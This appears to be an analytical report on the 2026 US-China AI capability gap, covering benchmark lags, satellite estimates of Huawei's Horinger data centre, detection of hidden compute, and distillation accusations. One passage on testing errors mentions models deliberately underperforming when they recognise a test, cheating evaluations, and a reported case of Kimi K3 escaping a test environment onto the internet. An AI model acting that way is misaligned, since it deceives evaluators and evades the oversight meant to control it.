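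Officials gave Axios' *Behind the Curtain* a fuller explanation, saying that the rapid rise of Chinese and Japanese models was part of the reason for the urgency. The article reports that both countries had "gotten closer, faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". The Japanese example was a product that switches between other companies' models, so it was poor evidence that a Japanese lab had caught up. The evidence for China was stronger. Z.ai, another Beijing lab, had just released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that UK AISI found to be four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

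The account suggests that the agencies expected China to progress more slowly than it did. But the officials are anonymous, and the article doesn't include the forecast or identify the agencies that made it, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies missed a hidden project or extended an old trend. GLM-5.2 was public, and the June 2026 statement came a year and a half after another public Chinese model had surprised Washington.

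David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months in the same month, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Three weeks later, Moonshot released a model that led many people to think the lead was less than six months.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later that month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model. It immediately ranked first in front-end coding on Arena, an evaluation platform, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, and cost 40 percent less. Artificial Analysis placed it third on its index, behind Fable 5, which had then been out for 37 days, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been out for seven.

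Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead" was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Fedasiuk wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China lagged by six to eight months. Shen, in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that the gap had narrowed to "a matter of weeks". Sacks called the result concerning and, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), used it to argue against regulating American labs.

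K3 surprised specialists as well as officials. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis, which produced the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's spending, had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

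The claim that the lead had gone depended heavily on which tests one used. Scaling01 worked out the backward-looking gap for K3 on two indexes:

| Index | Gap from the nearest American models | Gap between the two countries' trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| ECI (scaling01's own estimate of K3's score) | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems, which are useful in ordinary work and which K3 handled very well, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI covers a broader range of subjects and adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. K3 did less well on the ECI, partly because it was weaker at advanced mathematics. It still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on Epoch's FrontierMath test. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had reported, but 24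 of the 35 were about vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or long documents.

A week after the release, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of the model's hacking abilities. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. In one test, K3 had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

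The institutes did not convert these results into months, and called them preliminary because they could run only a few tests on K3 before its weights came out. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do, so comparing a Chinese model with them required special access from the American companies.

The evidence suggests that Moonshot had nearly caught up in some kinds of coding but was several months behind overall. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated the overall lag at no less than four months and most probably six, adding, "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now." If models improve faster, a six-month lag can mean a larger difference in ability than an eight-month lag used to.

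### Estimates from August to December

Estimates still differed after July. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited experts who put the lag at three to six months. A Mozilla report put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's September article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might be up to nine months, and linked it to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger one's outputs.

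| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, five fields | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Best open-weight models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, two indexes | 1.2 to 5.3 months |
| thezvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |
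| Khanna, August 2026 | Expert opinion after Kimi K3 | 3 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Mozilla's figure for Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| Ahmed, November 2026 | Where the lag may be heading | Up to 9 months |

No two rows of the table use the same tests, and the last figure is an upper limit on what may happen, so the table doesn't show that China caught up and then slipped back. A renewed widening of the lag is still plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 in July, and both generations have since come out. A lag measured on the day of a big Chinese release will nearly always be smaller than one measured after the next big American release.

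Some widely quoted estimates give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent by October. These percentages are a poor guide to the lag in months, because when two models approach full marks on a test, the difference between their scores shrinks even if one is far more capable. This is why V4 and GPT-5.5 look almost equal in CAISI's mathematics results.

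### The lag between internal models

All these estimates compare release dates, which come some time after each country's labs first have a given capability. Suppose an American lab had a model of some level of ability on date *A* and released it on date *A′*, while a Chinese lab had one as good on date *C* and released it on date *C′*. The public lag is *C′* − *A′*. The true lag is *C* − *A*, which can be rewritten as:

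*C* − *A* = (*C′* − *A′*) + (*A′* − *A*) − (*C′* − *C*)

In words:

**True lag = public lag + the time the American lab had its model before release − the time the Chinese lab had its model before release**

A public lag of five months is consistent with almost any answer a policymaker might fear or hope for. These numbers are illustrative.

| Public lag | American lab's time before release | Chinese lab's time before release | True lag |
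|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 4 months | 1 month | 8 months |
| 5 months | 4 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5 months | 1 month | 6 months | None |

Anyone can estimate the first term by testing, but the second has to come from American companies, because the law largely prevents American agencies from collecting it in secret. Anthropic disclosed in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model, that its employees had been able to use Mythos Preview since 24 February 2026. It released the model on 7 April, but only to selected organisations. The public got a model of similar ability, Fable 5, on 9 June. The second term is therefore about 1.4 months if a restricted release counts and 3.5 months if it doesn't. The February date is also uncertain, since scaling01 points out that the version staff first used may not have been the one Anthropic later described.

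The date also has to be for a model of similar capability. K3 falls between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, so calculating its true lag requires knowing when OpenAI's staff first had those models, not when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, an apparently anonymous forum comment, starts with the public gap of under two months between Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, then raises it to about six months because Anthropic already had Mythos in February. But Mythos was much better than K2.6, so the comment is about how far ahead the best American internal model was, which is worth knowing but is different from K2.6's lag.

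Governments can learn the third term only through intelligence, unless a Chinese lab discloses it. One guess, from the same comment, is that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. Another, from Scaling01, is that Chinese labs do less safety testing, which could add another month to the true lag. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". If so, the third term is large and the public lag overstates the American lead.

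American policy can also change the public lag without affecting the true one. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. Such delays increase the second term. If Chinese labs keep releasing models in the meantime, the public lag shrinks by the same amount, and China appears to be catching up even if its researchers have done nothing new. Scaling01 thinks K3's apparent success was partly due to American labs holding back their strongest models because they were unsure what the government would allow.

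Beijing, by contrast, can ask Moonshot or DeepSeek for the third term but would have to spy on American labs to get the second. Its agencies are free to try, so Beijing could in principle obtain both terms while Washington had neither.

### Errors in the tests themselves

The first term can also be wrong, because a model's score may not reflect its ability. Labs know which benchmarks journalists and customers look at, and can train for them. That could explain the difference between DeepSeek's two-month figure and CAISI's eight-month one, but so could DeepSeek publishing only its best results. Thezvi suspected that K3, too, was better on benchmarks than in practice. Private tests are the best defence, but they stay private only if the testers run the model on their own machines, which open weights allow. If a Chinese model is available only through its maker's servers, the maker receives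 every question the testers ask.

A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. If it recognised a test and deliberately did badly, the lag would look longer than it was. Cheating would make the lag look shorter, because a tester who checks only final answers could count some of it as skill. The evidence about K3 points towards cheating. Khanna's letter cites a security researcher who reported in August that K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet, and described it as willing to pursue a goal "by any means necessary".

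Testers can also underestimate a model if their set-up doesn't bring out its full capabilities. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. A military or intelligence service that downloaded the same weights could spend months on that tuning. Testing a single copy also doesn't show how many copies a country has the compute to run.

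Finally, a government needs a stable team to repeat these tests, and CAISI has had trouble keeping one. According to Khanna's letter, the administration removed one director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, and the next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. He also cites press reports that officials had blocked the centre from publishing some of its model assessments. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration and was asking for an explanation, so the reasons remain in dispute. But if CAISI measures a lag and cannot publish it, Congress and the public must rely on bloggers and the labs' own benchmarks.

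## Counting chips and data centres from outside: Huawei's site in Horinger

CAISI could measure V4 only because DeepSeek had released it, but computing capacity is visible much earlier. A large data centre takes about two years to build, and satellites pass over it throughout construction. An outside government can therefore estimate a country's future training capacity before developers there use it to train a model.

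Cottier and Bye (2026) give a worked example in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November. They studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, and found that it is one of the largest AI data centres in China, with about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

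### From rooftops to chips

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, on land where villages used to stand. Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution commercial satellite images and studied the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units show roughly how much power the computers inside can draw. This is called the building's IT power, and it excludes the power used for cooling.

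The northern zone has far fewer cooling towers than the other two. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye judged the northern buildings unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the south and two in the west, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts (MW).

Epoch AI then had to work out which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the spinning blades of the cooling fans have coloured "ghosts", because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Judging by these signs, three of the four buildings were working by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI relied on a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" in September, and allowed three more months for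 Huawei to install the servers.

To compare Chinese and American chips, Epoch AI counts in H100-equivalents, one being the peak computing speed of a single Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in its directory of data centres, gives running totals for the campus as each building opens:

| Building | Working by | Total IT power | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (west) | June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
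| 4 (south) | May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 5 (south) | August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| 2 (west) | December 2026 (estimate) | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| 6 (south) | February 2028 (estimate) | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first four buildings come to 216 MW here instead of 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use.

Power alone doesn't reveal which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred that from Huawei's estimated sales, on the assumption that a chip starts work four months after its sale. They concluded that the three working buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. That works out at about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the server and networking equipment. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C performs at about 0.76 of an H100:

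170 MW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 113,000 chips

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The older chips add a little more, bringing Epoch AI's estimate to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.1 million, about 14 times the central estimate. Across the whole interval, Horinger would have between 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so Colossus 2 is clearly larger even though Horinger's size is quite uncertain.

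Some of the inputs are less reliable than the images. The 76 percent occupancy rate is for the whole Horinger New Area, not for Huawei's campus, and if Huawei had filled every rack, the total would be about 107,000. Cottier and Bye also checked their estimate against Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of them. This shows that the estimate is possible but doesn't independently confirm it, because they had already used the same sales figures to decide which chips were in the buildings.

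The study also depended on what Huawei and Chinese officials chose to publish. The images showed the buildings, the cooling and the signs of operation. Huawei's documents indicated that the campus had servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and the figure for the chips' speed also came from Huawei. The occupancy rate and the September filing came from public reports and announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as an independent check because analysts can't rely on company publications alone. At Horinger, analysts also needed the publications to interpret the imagery. If Huawei and Chinese officials stopped publishing, outsiders could still estimate the site's power but would have a much vaguer idea of its computing capacity.

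Even so, this method gives far more notice than testing models does. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, 20 months before the first building was running. Only one new building was under construction in August 2026, so Cottier and Bye could project that Horinger would stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

### From power to training compute

The same reasoning works for any site whose power is known:

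**Chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server**

**Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives a rating of about 14.3 kW for a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 1.8 kW per chip. Cottier and Bye rate a B200 at about 2.5 H100s, which makes its peak speed about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that the whole site trains one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation, the figure that Parshall uses:

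946 MW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 526,000 chips

526,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is more than a thousand times the size of DeepSeek's V3 run. The chip count equals 1.3 million H100s, somewhat above the 1.1 million implied by Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger. The two estimates would match at 2.1 kW per chip.

The table below changes one input at a time and then all of them together. The ranges are illustrative.

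| Input | Central value | Range | Result (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.8 kW | 2.1 to 1.6 kW | 3.9 to 5.1 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% to 50% | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 50 to 200 days | 2.3 to 9.1 |
| Share of the site on one run | 100% | 25% to 100% | 1.1 to 4.5 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 16-bit to 8-bit | 4.5 to 9.1 |
| All together | | | 0.36 to 26 |

The last row spans a factor of 70, even though every case assumes the same 946 MW. Better satellite images would hardly narrow that range. The biggest uncertainties are how much of the site the operator uses for one model, for how long, and at what numerical precision. An outsider would have to learn these from the operator or its staff.

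Comparing sites by power alone can also mislead. Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same computing. SemiAnalysis found the same ratio by comparing the specifications of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with those of an Nvidia GB200 rack. Huawei's system has about five times as many chips, each a third as fast.

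China's government can do the same calculation for Colossus 2. With satellites, it can see about as much of a large site as American officials can without asking the company for information.

### Counting a whole country's chips

Estimates of a country's computing capacity start with chip production because nobody has a complete list of data centres. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and estimated that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

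One of Huawei's main limits is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia a 99-fold advantage, so Huawei's output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggled memory could raise that figure, but Nvidia would probably still lead. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

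Huawei's output accounts for only part of China's total stock of chips, since Chinese companies also buy chips from abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. In that case, an American licensing decision would affect the total more than Huawei's production would.

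Smuggled chips are harder to count. One approach is to take all the chips ever sold and subtract those with known owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. This is a very loose upper limit on what smugglers or secret projects might have. A million H100s would be nearly as powerful as Colossus 2.

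Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which was legal under American law when the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the practice in May. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200s through a cloud company in Japan. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100s, nearly half of Horinger's working capacity. Neither a survey of data centres in China nor a count of the chips Chinese companies own would include these rented chips.

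Some of this rented capacity belongs to American companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that no rule caps how much a customer can use remotely, and that if cloud providers track Chinese use, they don't appear to share the figure with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for "know your customer" rules, which would make providers check who is renting, and expresses hope that Washington secretly has a credible estimate. Satellites can't detect how much Chinese customers rent, but American cloud companies' billing records should show at least part of it. The government could require the companies to hand over that information.

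### Finding a hidden data centre

Horinger was easy to find because Huawei wasn't hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a site can be before satellites fail to notice it:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What is visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
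| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. They acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin, since it comes from one researcher's image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, they add. But the threshold also assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site, and they say nobody can rule out a secret one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

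Scher and Thiergart give their top feasibility rating, "high", to visual satellites, thermal imaging, human sources and financial intelligence on chip purchases, and expect each to take less than a year to set up. A "high" rating means only that there is no major technical obstacle. The ratings also assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They also judge that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. Hundreds of ordinary data centres use more. Twenty of these clusters, linked together, would make a 100,000-chip system. Scher and Thiergart argue that a determined state could easily afford to split the work this way, even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent.

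In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images and open sources as supplements, since a careful violator could get around both. They have more hope for whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies, because frontier models need many people. The published lists of contributors have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, and probably leave out those who built and maintained the data centres. Hiding a data centre from satellites can also involve more people. A state that put one underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres, and someone there could talk. Baker and colleagues still call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. There may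 also be fewer people to ask as AI takes over more of the work.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kW day and night, as much as 20 American households. That load would stand out if it had its own meter. British Columbia's power company, BC Hydro, used feeder and meter data to find illegal cannabis farms of about this size, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

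An operator could instead hide the chips behind the meter of a large factory or office. Inspectors would then have to visit buildings at random. If *k* of *N* possible host sites contain hidden chips and inspectors visit *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ

Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 sites that could each hide 16 chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP over two years would need about 130 of them, and fewer than 3,000 visits a year would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be harder to catch because it would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. DeepSeek's V3 run used only a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

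These numbers hold only if inspectors recognise hidden chips whenever they visit the right building, and the operator draws power from the grid. Inspectors also need meter data and the right to enter, which a government can obtain at home, subject to its own laws. But China won't let American officials inspect factories in Inner Mongolia, so the home government has a clear advantage over a foreign one in finding small hidden sites.

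The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, is more optimistic about catching secret training runs. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep one secret. That may be right under the agreement MIRI proposes, in which countries would register their chips and accept inspections. No such agreement exists, so an outside government has much less to work with. Most chips are missing from public maps even though nobody has hidden them. Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

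### From compute to capability

An estimate of compute can still rule out some training runs. On the assumptions used above for Colossus 2, Horinger's three working buildings would need more than four years to complete the 100-day run of 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so if an American lab did such a run, Huawei could not repeat it there any time soon. The buildings may need even longer, because Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, which would lower the chips' utilisation.

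But the upper limit is high compared with what some good models have needed. On the same assumptions, Horinger could repeat the V3 training run in a little over a day.

A simple calculation shows how poorly compute predicts the lag between countries. Suppose one side has *R* times as much compute, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability by a factor of *g* each year. If nothing else mattered, the weaker side would catch up with the stronger side's present position after:

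Lag in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's capacity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of 3 for *g*, which gives a lag of 2.4 years. The highest estimate Barnett cites, 60, gives about eight months. Most of the lags testers measured in 2026 were between four and nine months, at or below the short end of this range. The largest site in each country is a crude stand-in for the compute behind its best model, but the result suggests that something besides Chinese chips is keeping the lag short, perhaps rented compute or imitation of American methods.

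RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, despite China's much smaller stock of chips. The tests suggest this prediction was premature. But RAND was right that chip counts and benchmark scores could lead to different conclusions. It expected America's larger stock to matter more for spreading AI through the economy than for the ranking of the best models.

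Researchers can also develop good methods with very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. Researchers still need larger computers to learn which ideas work at full scale, and some of the most important innovations help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A country with few chips can therefore have many good ideas but will be slower to find out which ones matter.

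A chip count also doesn't show how Huawei uses the chips. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves many kinds of users. The cooling towers would look much the same if a single lab took over one of the buildings to train a frontier model.

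## Distillation of American models: evidence that came from company logs

Chinese models are closer in capability to American ones than China's stock of chips would suggest. This may be partly due to distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. During 2026, American companies, and then the American government, accused Chinese labs of doing this on a huge scale. Much of the evidence came from the companies, which can see who queries their models and what those users ask.

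### How distillation works and why it leaves traces

Google researchers first developed distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Its main use today is making training data, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", keeps the good answers and trains a weaker "student" on them. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models this way. Distillation doesn't transfer the teacher's weights, so it can shorten some stages of building a model but can't copy the teacher outright.

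A small example comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the output of one expensive query.

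A teacher model can also grade the student model's answers, since reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. DeepSeek also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to them. This produced examples of reasoning for training another model.

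Unless the teacher is an open-weight model, all these requests pass through computers that its owner controls or rents. The owner can record each request's account, payment method, network address, time and text. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs use resellers that run large numbers of fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

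Distillation is hard to detect by looking at one account at a time. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could match. An analyst can detect it by grouping accounts that share payment methods, send requests at coordinated times and together repeat nearly the same prompt tens of thousands of times. Connecting the group to a particular lab takes further evidence. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched similar metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

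### The accusations from February to November

American companies had noticed the practice well before 2026. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" it had distilled OpenAI's models.

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House committee on China about what it saw as continuing attempts by DeepSeek, "including through new, obfuscated methods", in a passage quoted by Defense One (2026). Google published a report on similar attempts against Gemini the same day. Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed account:

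| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, and use of software tools |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the Chinese company had released the model it was training, so Anthropic had some idea of what that model was learning to do. American officials had no such warning before R1. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

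The White House made its own accusation on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum to government departments that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. PC Gamer, which quotes the memo, reports that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander". Kratsios named no companies. In a cable soon afterwards, the State Department asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments and, according to TechRadar, named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

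On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three labs in the cable. The agencies said that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

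Two House committees then published a joint report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the investigation was mainly about American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They could not have demanded these from Moonshot, but they could ask Anysphere about the Moonshot model it had used to build its own.

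One of the report's five findings is about distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee, which led the work with the China committee, says that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The same finding criticises American firms for helping to supply Chinese labs with training data. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees cite a press report putting these sales at about $500 million a year. Chinese labs can therefore buy some of their American training data openly, and Washington could obtain the sellers' invoices much more easily than evidence of fraudulent accounts.

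### Company logs or government intelligence

The documents differ a lot in how much they reveal about their evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese labs made over 16 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts | Anthropic, February | Company logs, in some cases confirmed by other companies |
| DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models | OpenAI, February | The company's own observations, presumably including logs |
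| Foreign entities were running industrial-scale campaigns | White House, April | Unclear |
| Six Chinese labs distilled a long list of American models | NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Unclear, though logs could supply most of the details |
| The Chinese government was likely aware | NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Unclear, but company logs alone could hardly show it |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models | House Homeland Security Committee, November | The September advisory, classified briefings and talks with American labs |

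The September advisory is the hardest to classify. In their accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies cite only DeepSeek's paper on V3. They list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so no single company's logs could have been enough. Either several companies contributed, or the agencies had their own sources.

At least one entry probably came from somewhere other than the American developer's logs. The agencies say that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without OpenAI seeing anything. The agencies might have learned of this by spying on Moonshot, from a public document, or from the records of a cloud company that hosts the model. They also say that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's logs could show that Moonshot had queried Fable 5, but not whether it used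 the answers for training.

The advisory's dates also don't fit together. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them came out after DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek published updated versions of both models later that year, which may account for some of the mismatch. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the period the advisory describes. This may be careless drafting, and it doesn't mean that the campaigns never happened, but it makes the advisory a poor guide to how much distillation contributed to the original R1, which surprised Washington.

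The accusations are not independent evidence either. Anthropic announced in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, and two months later the State Department named the same three labs. The House committees relied on the September advisory and consulted American labs. An official who treated each document as new confirmation might count the same logs several times.

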